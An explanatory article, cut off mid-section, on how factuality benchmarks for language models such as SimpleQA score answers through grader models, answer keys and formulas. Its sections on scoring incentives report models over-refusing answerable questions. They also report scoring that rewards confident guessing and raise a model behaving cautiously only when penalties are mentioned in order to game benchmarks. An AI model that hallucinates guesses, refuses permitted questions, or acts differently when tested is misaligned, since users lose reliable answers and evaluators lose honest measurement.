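# Factuality evaluation of language models: how graders, reference answers and metric design determine what a score means

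## How a factuality score is produced

A language model is a computer program that has learned to write from a very large body of text. Much of what it writes about the world is true, but some is false, and these errors, which researchers call hallucinations, often read as fluently as the rest. Factuality evaluation is the effort to measure how often a model's statements are true. Developers publish factuality scores alongside new models, and independent testers publish their own. Most of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a fixed procedure for marking the answers.

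An evaluator sends a question to the model, usually with some instructions, and the model writes an answer. A grader then labels the answer, for example as "correct" or "incorrect", by comparing it with a reference answer that the benchmark's makers consider correct. The reference answers together form the answer key. The grader can be a person or a simple text-matching program, but today it is usually another language model following written instructions, called the grading prompt. A formula then turns the labels for all the questions into the reported score.

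### The question and its reference answer

OpenAI released a benchmark called SimpleQA in October 2024. It makes a good running example because its questions, code and grading prompt are all public. According to *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which presents a smaller, corrected edition from Google, the original quickly became an industry standard. SimpleQA contains 4,326 short questions. One asks for the day, month and year on which the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* Gold. The reference answer is October 23, 2018.

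SimpleQA's questions are worded more precisely than most people would word them in conversation, largely because of the benchmark's rules. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), who introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, required every question to have a single, indisputable answer. A question that asks only "when" leaves open whether the year is enough. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" has at least two right answers, Chicago and the law firm Sidley & Austin, so the question has to specify a city or a company. The answer must also stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a running television series has to name the season. And the answer must have been available by the end of 2023, so that the test is fair to all models with training data up to that date.

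OpenAI hired human annotators to write the questions and link each answer to a supporting web page. Another annotator then answered each question without seeing the original answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the annotators' sources came from at least two different websites and a ChatGPT classifier labeled the two answers as matching. Agreement between two people who searched the web is decent evidence that an answer is correct, but not proof, and Wei and colleagues themselves estimate that around 3% of the questions are faulty.

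While writing a question, the trainer also looked at responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could go on with the question only if at least one response was wrong. Low scores on SimpleQA are therefore partly a result of how OpenAI chose the questions. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of them correctly, but that is its score on obscure questions that at least one of a few closely related models had already got wrong, not a measure of how accurately it answered what people asked it in 2024. The questions were also hard for Anthropic's Claude models, which scored low even though they played no part in the selection.

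Other benchmark makers also choose questions that models have answered wrongly, sometimes with a stricter filter. For one of the four tests in Google's suite *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) started with questions that reflect the interests of many users. They kept only those that five different open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) had all answered wrongly.

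### What the model receives

The instructions that accompany a question differ between evaluators. In OpenAI's *simple-evals*, the company's published code for running SimpleQA and several other tests, the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models get a generic one-line message telling them that they are helpful assistants. Epoch AI, a research group, runs Google's corrected edition of SimpleQA on many models. According to its *SimpleQA Verified* page, since 27 August 2026 every question has come with the remark "This is a guessing game, not a test" and a request for a single best guess. When given only the question, Claude Haiku 4.5 had declined to answer 82% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 2% of the time. Under the new wording, the average rate of declining across the retested models fell from 15% to under 1%.

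*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from the testing company Artificial Analysis, gives nearly the opposite instruction. It tells the model to answer only if it is confident, and that abstaining is better than answering incorrectly. Abstention therefore depends partly on the instructions, so the abstention rate on a single benchmark is not a fixed trait of the model.

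Technical settings can also affect the score. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for a UK government collection of evaluation code, lists a default temperature (the randomness in the model's word choice) of 0.5 for SimpleQA and 1.0 for the corrected edition. Its developers also found that capping output at 2,048 tokens (word fragments) lowered the accuracy of OpenAI's small model GPT-5 nano.

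### How the grader assigns a label

The SimpleQA grader is a ChatGPT model. It receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's answer, and returns one letter that stands for correct, incorrect or not attempted. The grader does not look anything up, so its label records whether the answer agrees with the reference answer, which shows whether the answer is true only if the reference answer is right.

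An answer is correct if it fully contains the reference answer and does not contradict it. It is incorrect if it contradicts the reference answer in any way, even tentatively. If it neither gives the full reference answer nor contradicts it, the label is "not attempted". Models rarely reply with a bare date, so the grading prompt has to handle other forms of answer. A few invented replies to the *Cry Pretty* question show how it does this.

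Suppose a model writes that the RIAA certified the album Gold on October 23, 2018, and adds that it was Underwood's sixth studio album. This answer counts as correct. In a similar example, the prompt tells the grader to accept an answer that names Barack Obama's daughters and also gives their dates of birth. If "sixth" were wrong, the answer would probably still pass, because the grader has only the certification date to compare it with.

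The reply "I'm not sure, but I think it was October 23, 2018" is also correct, because the prompt permits hedging and guessing as long as the reply contains the full answer and no errors. If the date given were October 24, the reply would be labeled "incorrect" despite the stated doubt. A reply that offers both dates is also incorrect under OpenAI's prompt, which applies that label to any list of candidates that includes a wrong one. Haas and colleagues later changed the label to "not attempted" for replies that give no single final answer.

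A reply of "October 2018" is harder to grade. By the definitions it should count as not attempted, because it contradicts nothing and leaves out the day. Yet one example in the prompt labels the reply "Malia" to the question about the two daughters "incorrect". A reply that names Malia but expresses uncertainty about the other daughter is labelled "not attempted". In OpenAI's own quality checks, the grader also marked an answer incorrect when a human trainer gave only the year in reply to a question about the month and year. So "October 2018" on its own would most likely be marked incorrect, while "October 2018, but I don't know the day", which gives the same information about the album, would have a good chance of being marked "not attempted".

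Some benchmarks have added labels for replies that are hard to grade as simply correct or incorrect. Jackson and colleagues use "partially correct" for an answer that is accurate but not detailed enough. For example, one of their questions asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The reference answer is 24.8, so a reply of 25 is partially correct. Cheng and colleagues let the grader answer "unknown" when it cannot tell whether the reply and the reference answer agree. They also average three separate grades for each reply.

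### Why a language model does the marking

A simpler method, standard for years, is to have a program check whether the answer matches the reference answer character for character. The usual version, exact match, ignores capital letters, punctuation and articles, and then accepts an answer only if it appears on the list of reference answers. A model that wrote "23 October 2018" would fail the *Cry Pretty* question. *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation (2023)* records such a failure, where the reference answer was "8 September 2010" and the model wrote a full sentence containing "September 8, 2010".

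Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They collected 12 systems' answers to 301 questions from Natural Questions, an older benchmark. Two people judged each answer with the help of a search engine, without knowing which system had produced it, and another person settled disagreements. InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, scored 12.6% by exact match and 71.4% by human judgement. More than half of the matching failures were answers that meant the same as the reference answer, such as "B. R. Ambedkar" for "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar", or a sentence about Michael Jordan's return to basketball where the reference answer was only "1995". In other cases the reference answers were incomplete. For example, one system was marked wrong for giving Jicheng as a former name of Beijing, which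 is correct, because the reference answer was Peking.

Exact match lowered some systems' scores more than others, so it ranked them incorrectly. The system with the best exact-match score rose from 53.2% to 73.1% under human judgement, but a version of InstructGPT that had seen some example questions and answers rose from 33.9% to 75.8% and overtook it. Exact match penalised models for writing in sentences, which the newer models did more than the older ones. Human judges avoid this problem, but they are slow and expensive, and a developer that wants to test a dozen models on SimpleQA would have to pay for more than 50,000 judgements. A grader model is appealing mainly because it can recognise a date in either order and costs very little.

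### From labels to a reported score

Once every answer has a label, the scores are calculated from the label counts. In OpenAI's SimpleQA paper, Wei and colleagues report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and 36.1% incorrectly, and did not attempt the remaining 35%. Its accuracy, the share of correct answers among all questions, is 28.9%, while its accuracy on attempted questions is 44.5%. The paper also combines these two measures into an F-score, which is 35.0. Epoch AI prefers plain accuracy because it is easier to interpret.

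### Other things that go by the name of factuality

SimpleQA covers only a small part of what people might mean by a truthful model. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an earlier benchmark, tests for a different weakness with 817 questions to which common misconceptions suggest a false answer. The questions span 38 categories, such as health and law. *TruthfulQA* counts "I don't know" as truthful, so it separately scores whether an answer is informative.

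A more basic distinction is between factuality, which is whether a statement is true of the world, and faithfulness, which is whether it agrees with a document the model has been given. If a magazine article misprints the *Cry Pretty* date as October 25, a model that is given the article and repeats that date is faithful but factually wrong, while one that answers "October 23" from memory is correct but unfaithful. Cheng and colleagues use the word "factuality" for both but test them separately. In their December 2025 results, OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on questions from memory and 36.2% on faithfulness to documents, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. The tests have different questions and rules, so the difference between one model's two scores means little. The reversal in the order of the two models is more informative, but it is not visible in the headline "FACTS Score",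 which averages all four tests in the suite.

A score also depends on whether the model can search. In a closed-book test, the model answers from what it learned in training, without documents or the web. The scores in OpenAI's announcement of its benchmark, *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), are closed-book, as are those for Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience. A model that can search is no longer tested only on what it learned in training. Haas and colleagues found that models with access to tools came close to a perfect score on their edition of SimpleQA.

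Jackson and colleagues argue that closed-book tests are still useful even though many chatbots can now search. They say that a model needs some knowledge to search well, for instance to understand an acronym in the user's question, and that a model that knows more can search less often, which saves time and money. The argument is reasonable, but closed-book accuracy is only one part of what makes a search-assisted answer reliable, so such answers still need to be tested directly.

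For that purpose, evaluators need questions that take more than one search to answer. Cheng and colleagues ask, for example, for the earliest film written by the creator of *The Sopranos* (the answer is *Grave of the Vampire*). The model must find the person, then the films, then their dates. They give every model the same search engine because the score depends on the search tool as well as the model.

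SimpleQA has only short answers. Wei and colleagues chose them because a long answer can contain dozens of factual claims and is much harder to grade. They left open whether models that do well on short answers also do well on long ones. One way to grade a longer answer is to compare it with a list of facts. In the image test of Cheng and colleagues, human annotators write such a list for each picture, and a response passes only if it covers the essential facts and contradicts nothing. One model's long description of a mural covered all four essential facts but failed because it said the artist's name was in white when it was in black. SimpleQA's grader would probably have let a slip like that pass as extra detail. Another approach is to split the answer into single claims and check each one against evidence.

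The question, the instructions and access to search all affect what a model writes. The same answers can also get different scores depending on which grader marks them, which answer key the grader uses, and which formula turns the labels into a number.

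## What the arithmetic of a score implies

Even if a grader labels every answer correctly, the evaluator must combine the numbers of correct answers (c), incorrect answers (i) and abstentions (n) into a score. Evaluators use several formulas for this, and different formulas can rank the same two models in opposite orders.

### The same labels under five formulas

In these terms, accuracy is c / (c + i + n) and accuracy on attempted questions is c / (c + i). The F-score that Wei and colleagues report for SimpleQA is the harmonic mean of these two numbers, a kind of average that stays closer to the smaller one. Written in counts, it simplifies to:

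F-score = 2c / (2c + 2i + n)

The net score is the number of correct answers minus the number of incorrect ones, divided by the number of questions: (c − i) / (c + i + n). Jackson and colleagues multiply it by 100 and call it the Omniscience Index, the main result of their AA-Omniscience benchmark. The original version of the benchmark also has a hallucination rate, which is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total of incorrect answers and abstentions: i / (i + n).

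Two hypothetical models take the same 1,000-question test. Model A answers nearly every question, while Model B abstains on half.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 500 | 400 |
| Incorrect | 450 | 100 |
| Abstentions | 50 | 500 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 40% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 52.6% | 80% |
| F-score | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| Net score | 5 | 30 |
| Hallucination rate (incorrect ÷ incorrect plus abstentions) | 90% | 16.7% |

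Model A leads on accuracy, but Model B leads on everything else. Model A gives 100 more correct answers than Model B, but also 350 more incorrect ones, so it is better only if a wrong answer does less than about 29% (100/350) as much harm as a correct answer does good. That might be true for someone who is collecting leads and will check each one, but probably not for someone who acts on the answers directly.

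The SimpleQA results contain a more extreme case. GPT-4o answered 38.2% of the questions correctly and 60.8% incorrectly. Claude 3 Haiku, a small model, answered 5.1% correctly and 19.6% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. GPT-4o is far ahead on F-score, at 38.4 to 8.2, but Claude 3 Haiku has the higher net score, at −14.5 to −22.6.

All eight models that Wei and colleagues tested have negative net scores, so a program that replied "I don't know" to every question would beat them all with a score of 0. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that their index has the same weakness, and that such a program would have ranked 4th out of 36 models at launch. They point out that no real model came close to refusing everything, since the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%. A model can get a net score of 0 by refusing every question or by getting half of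 them right and half wrong, so the score is hard to interpret without the accuracy.

Hallucination rates are easy to misread because the denominator varies. Model A's 450 wrong answers are 45% of all the questions, 47.4% of the questions it attempted and 90% of the questions it did not get right. An author could report any of the three as its hallucination rate. On AA-Omniscience, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 26%, measured as a share of the questions it did not get right. Its accuracy was 16%, so it answered about 22% of all the questions incorrectly (26% of the remaining 84%). That is roughly 22 wrong answers for every 16 correct ones, a much higher share than the one in four that a reader might infer from the rate. The rate was low because the model abstained so often.

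The published formulas for AA-Omniscience include "partially correct" answers in the denominator of all three metrics and in the numerator of none, so these answers affect the scores exactly as abstentions do.

Papers also differ in what they call "accuracy". *Chinese SafetyQA* (2024), a benchmark modeled on SimpleQA, uses the word for the F-score, which would give Model B an "accuracy" of 53.3% instead of 40%. When a paper publishes the counts, readers can recalculate the scores and catch errors. For example, Wei and colleagues' results table lists GPT-4o at 38.0% for accuracy on attempted questions and 38.2% for plain accuracy, but the first can never be lower than the second. Recalculating from the counts gives 38.6% on attempted questions, which also fits the published F-score, so the 38.0% is almost certainly a misprint.

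### When guessing pays

Each formula also implies when a model should answer rather than abstain to maximize its expected score. Let q be the probability that the model's best guess is right.

Under plain accuracy, a wrong answer and an abstention both earn nothing, so any guess with a chance of being right is worth making. If each wrong answer instead costs k points, a guess earns 1 point with probability q and loses k points with probability 1 − q. On average it gains q − k(1 − q), which is positive only if:

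q > k / (1 + k)

The net score has a penalty of 1, so guessing raises the expected score only when confidence is above 50%. A penalty of 3 moves the threshold to 75%, and a penalty of 9 moves it to 90%. Wei and colleagues suggest this kind of score as an alternative to the F-score, and note that with a penalty of 9 none of their eight models would have scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues consider a penalty of one half for a future version. This would lower the threshold to 33%, and a model that answered everything and got half of it right would score 25, instead of the 0 it gets with a penalty of 1.

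A model raises its expected F-score by guessing whenever its probability of being right, q, is greater than half the F-score it would get by abstaining. If that F-score is 40, the model should guess whenever it is more than 20% sure. Suppose the model has c correct answers and would score 2c / D if it abstained on the question at hand. If it answers instead, D rises by 1 whether the answer is right or wrong, because the formula counts attempted questions twice and abstentions once. A correct answer also raises the numerator by 2. The expected score from answering is therefore (2c + 2q) / (D + 1), which is greater than 2c / D whenever q is greater than c / D, or half the F-score from abstaining.

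A guess raises a model's expected F-score whenever the guess's chance of being right is more than half the model's current F-score. Wei and colleagues warn that the F-score makes guessing worthwhile for a model that is at least 50% sure, which is true but understates the problem, because 50% would be the threshold only for a model with a perfect score. The best model in their table, OpenAI's o1-preview, had an F-score of 44.8, so it stood to gain from any guess with more than a 22.4% chance of being right.

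If Model B guessed at all 500 questions it left unanswered and got 30% of them right, it would gain 150 correct answers and 350 incorrect ones. Its F-score would rise from 53.3 to 55, and its accuracy from 40% to 55%, well past Model A. Its net score would drop from 30 to 10. Model B could match Model A's accuracy by getting only one in five of these questions right, so a lower accuracy does not show that a model knows less.

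The two remaining formulas reward abstaining. Answering another question raises expected accuracy on attempted questions only if the model is more likely to be right on that question than on those it has already answered, so the safest way to score 100% is to answer only the easiest question. A wrong answer raises the AA-Omniscience hallucination rate, but so does a right one, because it removes a question from the denominator. If Model B correctly answered one more question, its rate would go from 100 out of 600 to 100 out of 599. Any model can bring this rate to zero by abstaining on everything, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy.

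Real models do not necessarily follow any of these rules. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated how confident Google's Gemma 27B was in its answers, then let it abstain without telling it when it should. It was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 39%. A model maximizing its expected score would do this if the penalty for a wrong answer were 0.63 points. Gemma 27B is therefore too cautious to maximize plain accuracy and too willing to guess to maximize the net score, regardless of how much it knows.

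### The case against scoring only accuracy

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that these incentives help explain why models still hallucinate. Three of the four authors, including Kalai and Nachum, worked at OpenAI or had recently left, and the fourth is at Georgia Tech.

Their argument starts with pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help it work out the next one. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under simplified conditions, the error rate on facts without a pattern is at least roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the training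 text contains no errors. The result holds for models whose probabilities match the text they learned from, which is approximately what pretraining produces.

Later stages of training could teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the scoring discourages this. They compare a hypothetical model that always admits uncertainty when it should with a copy that guesses instead. The copy hallucinates more but scores higher on accuracy because some of its guesses are right. They also prove that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, because an abstention always earns zero while at least one possible answer has some chance of being correct.

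Kalai and colleagues then looked at ten influential benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, science and programming. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a grader model to rate chatbot replies from 1 to 10. The grader is instructed to give 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" could well score lower than an invented answer. They conclude that adding more hallucination benchmarks will not be enough, because a developer that trains its model to abstain will lose points on all the other benchmarks.

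OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper for a general audience, argues that the problem will not disappear as models become more accurate, because some questions have no answer that even the most capable model could find. Search does not change the incentive to guess, because when a search turns up nothing useful, a guess still has a better expected accuracy than an abstention.

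### Stated confidence targets

Kalai and colleagues propose adding a confidence target, such as 75%, and the corresponding penalty for mistakes to each benchmark question, so that the scoring rule is explicit to the model. The formula above gives a penalty of 3 points for a target of 75%. The 2025 paper prints 2 points, which would correspond to a target of 67%. They want to add such targets to the established benchmarks, including programming tests, and not just to specialized ones.

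Penalties for wrong answers are an old idea. India's entrance exam for engineering colleges has used them, as did earlier versions of the American SAT, and candidates for both were told the rules. Most hallucination benchmarks with penalties do not disclose them to the model. Kalai and colleagues argue that this makes the ranking depend on an arbitrary choice, because a model that abstains below 50% confidence will win under one penalty and lose under another. If the test states the penalty, a single model can adjust its behavior and be the best under every penalty.

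In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a follow-up article in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of scoring would affect a developer's decision. They applied a simple method for reducing hallucinations to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. With this method, the model answers the same question twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they do not.

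When the questions did not mention scoring, the method reduced every model's accuracy. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 49% to 42%, but its net score rose from 5 to 28. Grok 4's accuracy fell from 49% to 36%, while its net score rose from 2 to 21. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a method that prevented many false answers. When the questions stated the scoring, the method improved the scores of all four models at each of the four penalties tested, including zero.

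The results with penalties are better evidence for the proposal than the result with a penalty of zero. At zero, the model is instructed never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the agreement check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The accuracy gains of one or two percentage points therefore come from having a second try, and do not show that a model scored on accuracy can abstain without lowering its score.

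Confidence targets face several objections, some of which Kalai and colleagues raise themselves. People rarely tell a chatbot how sure it needs to be, so questions without stated targets are closer to real use in that respect. A model could also learn to abstain when a prompt mentions penalties but keep guessing in ordinary conversation. Its benchmark results would then improve, but its users would notice no difference.

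A single penalty also treats all mistakes alike, even though inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does little harm and overstating an elevator's load limit could be dangerous. And the scoring has no category for a reply such as "I would guess 1985", which many people would find more useful than a flat assertion or a refusal.

A more basic objection is that the proof concerns what maximizes a score, not what developers do. The survey of ten benchmarks shows that the incentive exists, but not how strongly it has shaped any particular model. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined most of Epoch AI's questions without extra instructions, so at least one major developer released a very cautious model while accuracy was the usual measure. The incentive is easier to demonstrate when the score is also the training signal. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology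 report that training models with a reward only for correct answers often makes their confidence less reliable and increases wrong answers in other subjects.

Their alternative is to have the model state its confidence along with its answer, and to subtract a Brier score from the reward. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model that says 90% and is wrong loses 0.81 points, while one that says 30% and is wrong loses 0.09. On average, the loss is smallest when the stated confidence equals the true probability of being right, so the model does best by stating its confidence honestly, however much it knows, and nobody has to choose a threshold. Kalai and colleagues object to relying on calibration, the match between confidence and outcomes, as a measure of hallucination. A model that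 gave only false answers would be perfectly calibrated if it attached a confidence of 0% to each.

It is also unclear how well models can follow a stated target. In the *Nature* experiment, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 when they did not use the agreement check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* found that Gemma 27B gave its own confidence too little weight when the prompt set a threshold. An extra percentage point of confidence offset only about 0.66 points of threshold, and the model abstained somewhat too often as a result.

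Earlier attempts to train a single model to follow different targets had failed, and some researchers suspected that one model could not do it. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, traced the failure largely to how the training method rescales rewards. The method compares a group of answers to the same question and rescales their rewards so that every group has the same spread. If a group contains only correct and incorrect answers, the rescaling cancels the size of the penalty, so the model receives the same signal whether the target is 10% or 90%.

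He and colleagues removed this step and kept the largest penalties from dominating the training. With a small open-weight model, raising the target from 10% to 90% then increased abstentions from about 19% to 49%, averaged over eight benchmarks. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from about 68% to 81%. So a single model can learn to adjust to different targets, although its accuracy was about nine points short when the prompt set the target at 90%.

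### Instructions work like part of the formula

Whether an instruction-following model answers or abstains depends partly on what it is told about mistakes. Changing the prompt can therefore alter a ranking just as changing the scoring formula can. Kalai and colleagues showed this with two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA. When the models were given only the questions, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, 20.6% against 16.0% for GPT-5-mini. When the prompt added that errors carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini moved ahead, with 21.8% against 20.2%.

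GPT-5-mini abstained on 63.2% of the bare questions but on only 1.5% under the new instructions. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its incorrect ones by 55.9, or nearly ten additional errors for each additional correct answer. Its net score fell from −4.8 to −54.9. The new instructions brought out some knowledge that the model had not shown before, but they added far too many errors for most real uses, and accuracy does not reflect those errors.

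Epoch AI uses this effect deliberately. In its "guessing game" prompt, it tells the model that there is no penalty for being wrong. It chose this wording after testing nine candidate instructions and the bare question on 12 models. With abstentions nearly gone, most of the disagreement between the formulas disappears. If n is zero, accuracy, accuracy on attempted questions and the F-score are equal, and the net score is twice the accuracy minus 100, so all four give the same ranking.

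This is a sensible way to compare how much models know, because models no longer lose points for being cautious. But the results show almost nothing about when a model would abstain on its own, which matters at least as much to someone relying on its answers. The AA-Omniscience prompt, which encourages abstention, preserves that information but does not specify how confident a model should be before it answers. The net score implies a threshold of 50%, but a model that abstained whenever its confidence was below 90% would also be following the prompt, and it would score lower as a result.

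### How grading errors move a score

All of these calculations assume that the labels are right. To see what happens when they are not, let p be the model's true accuracy, s the share of its correct answers that the grader marks correct, and t the share of its other answers that the grader does not mark correct. The reported accuracy then consists of the correct answers that the grader accepts and the wrong ones that it lets through:

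observed accuracy = p·s + (1 − p)(1 − t)

A grader with s = 0.98 and t = 0.95 accepts 98% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. This value of s is realistic. Wei and colleagues graded a person's answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions, and their figures imply that the grader accepted about 98% of the correct ones. If a model's true accuracy is 40%, then out of every 100 answers the grader accepts 39.2 of the 40 correct ones and 3 of the 60 wrong ones, so the observed accuracy is 42.2%. If the true accuracy is 90%, the observed accuracy is 88.7%.

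The same grader therefore overstates the accuracy of weak models and understates that of strong ones. The more questions a model gets wrong, the more wrong answers the grader can mistakenly accept and the fewer correct answers it can mistakenly reject. With these values, the two effects cancel at a true accuracy of about 71%. The gap between the two models shrinks from 50 points to 46.5, and a model that got everything right would score 98%.

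If s and t are known, the formula can be turned around:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − (1 − t)) / (s + t − 1)

For an observed accuracy of 42.2%, this gives (0.422 − 0.05) / 0.93, or 40%. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. The corrected score is only as accurate as the values used to calculate it. If people checked the grader's labels on 200 wrong answers and found t to be 95%, the margin of error on t would be about 3 points either way, which alone would add about 2 points of uncertainty to the corrected score.

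The correction also assumes that s and t are the same for every model. Suppose two models both have a true accuracy of 80%, but the grader accepts 98% of the first model's correct answers and only 92% of the second's, because the second writes longer replies. With t at 95% for both, their observed scores are 79.4% and 74.6%. An evaluator who corrects both scores with s = 0.98 will still find a gap, and it will look more trustworthy than before because the scores have been adjusted for grading errors.

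The values of s and t can differ between models even if the grader treats every model alike. Suppose the grader accepts 98% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones, but never marks an abstention as correct. For Model A, which rarely abstains, t is 95.5%. For Model B, which abstains on half of the questions, t is 99.2%. Their observed accuracies are 51.3% and 39.7%. An evaluator who corrects both with t = 0.95 will get 49.7% and 37.3%. This correction widens the gap between the models from 11.6 points to 12.4, when the true gap is 10. To avoid this, an evaluator would have to estimate s and t separately for each model, and estimate the grader's error rate on abstentions separately from its error rate on wrong answers.

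Grading errors have a larger effect on the net score than on accuracy. If the grader marks a wrong answer correct, the number of correct answers rises by one and the number of incorrect answers falls by one, so the net score changes by twice as much as accuracy does.

### The ceiling that a faulty key sets

When a reference answer is wrong, even a perfect grader will mark a true answer wrong. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question truthfully will score 97%. Wei and colleagues estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are faulty. Some of those have two defensible answers, and a truthful model will sometimes give the one that matches the reference, so its maximum score may be a little higher than 97%.

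These faults in the answer key hardly matter for a weak model. If the faults are spread evenly, a model with a true accuracy of 40% loses 1.2 points to them. It appears to get 61.2% of the questions wrong, but only about 2% of those apparent errors come from the key. A model with a true accuracy of 96% loses 2.9 points and appears to get 6.9% wrong, and about 42% of its apparent errors come from the key. As models improve, correct answers make up a larger share of what the benchmark counts as hallucination, and a developer that trains its model to avoid those "errors" would be teaching it to give false answers.

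A score clearly above the ceiling is a warning sign, because a model can reach it only by agreeing with reference answers that are wrong. The model may have learned the same mistakes from the same websites, or it may have seen the reference answers.

### Sampling error

A benchmark's questions are a sample of those its makers could have asked, and a different sample of the same kind would have given the model a slightly different score. For an accuracy of p on N questions, the standard error (the typical size of this variation) is √(p(1 − p) / N). With 1,000 questions and 50% accuracy, this is 1.6 percentage points, which gives a 95% margin of about ±3 points. At 90% accuracy, the margin is about ±2 points. For the 4,326 questions of the original SimpleQA, the margin is ±1.5 points at 50% accuracy.

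Scores on small subsets are much less reliable. Jackson and colleagues published 600 of their 6,000 questions and advise against using the public questions to compare models within a subject area. If their six domains were of equal size, each would have about 100 public questions, and the margin of error on 100 questions is about ±10 points.

The net score varies more than accuracy because each question can raise or lower it. On 1,000 questions, Model A's net score of 5 has a margin of about ±6, so it might not be above zero, while Model B's score of 30 has a margin of ±4. When AA-Omniscience launched, Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest Omniscience Index, 4.8, with a margin of about ±2 on 6,000 questions.

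When two models answer the same questions, an evaluator can compare them more precisely than these margins suggest, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. The comparison depends on the number of questions that only one of the two answers correctly. GPT-5-mini and o4-mini had accuracies of 21.8% and 20.2%. A test that treated their answers as unrelated would have given a p-value of about 0.07, which researchers would not usually call significant. Kalai and colleagues compared the models question by question and found a p-value below 0.01.

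Repeating a test with the same questions measures the randomness in what the models and the grader write, but not the sampling error that comes from the choice of questions. Jackson and colleagues ran their test ten times with some of the models, and the index had a standard deviation below 0.005. That figure is presumably from before multiplying by 100, which would make the limit half a point.

A larger benchmark reduces sampling error but not errors in the grading or the answer key. With 100,000 questions, the margin of sampling error on an accuracy of about 40% would be only ±0.3 points, but with the grader described above, a model with a true accuracy of 40% would still score 42.2%.

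## Experiments that change only the grader

Researchers measure how much a score depends on its grader by keeping a set of answers fixed and changing only the grader, its instructions or the material it is given. Any difference in the scores then comes from the grading.

### Thirteen graders, one set of answers

Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, ran one of the earlier experiments of this kind. They had nine models, from small versions of Meta's Llama 2 to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, answer 400 questions from the TriviaQA quiz collection. Eleven language models and two text-matching programs then graded the answers against the reference answers. The researchers chose quiz questions because people rarely disagree about how to mark them. In a check on 1,200 answers, three human markers agreed with their majority verdict 98.5% of the time on average.

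GPT-4 Turbo and the two largest Llama 3 graders came closest to the human marking, but even their scores differed from it by up to 5 points. That is about three times the gap between GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA when errors carried no penalty.

A grader can agree closely with people and still produce an inaccurate score. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts four answers in a hundred and wrongly rejects four others. It agrees with people 92% of the time, but its score is correct because the errors cancel out. A grader that wrongly rejects five answers and makes no other errors agrees with people 95% of the time, but its score is 5 points too low. Thakur and colleagues found graders with more than 90% agreement overall whose scores for individual models were off by more than 10 points. They recommend Scott's pi, which discounts the agreement that two markers would reach by chance. The best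 graders reached about 0.88, and the human markers 0.96.

Graders had the most trouble with incomplete answers. GPT-4 Turbo marked answers incorrect 98% of the time when they named the wrong person or thing, but only 34% of the time when they left out part of the required detail. Llama 3 70B caught only 23% of these incomplete answers. One such answer listed the Tudor monarchs as "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth", without the numbers for the last three. The reply "October 2018" to the *Cry Pretty* question raises the same difficulty. Some weaker graders also failed on much easier cases. Llama 2 70B, for instance, marked many replies correct that consisted only of "Yes" or "Sure".

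The graders did better at ranking the nine models than at scoring them. A simple program that checks whether the reference answer appears anywhere in the reply produced almost the same ranking as the human markers, with a rank correlation of 0.99. But the nine models ranged from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to GPT-4 Turbo, so many were easy to tell apart. The result is weak evidence about whether a simple grader can rank today's leading models, which are often a few points apart. The graders are also more than two years old.

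### When the reference answer is wrong

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested whether graders follow the reference answers they are given by replacing those answers with wrong ones. For each question, drawn from four public datasets, they generated two sentence-length answers, one matching the original reference and one matching the wrong one. Thirteen language models graded both answers under each reference. A grader that follows its instructions will accept whichever answer matches the reference in its prompt.

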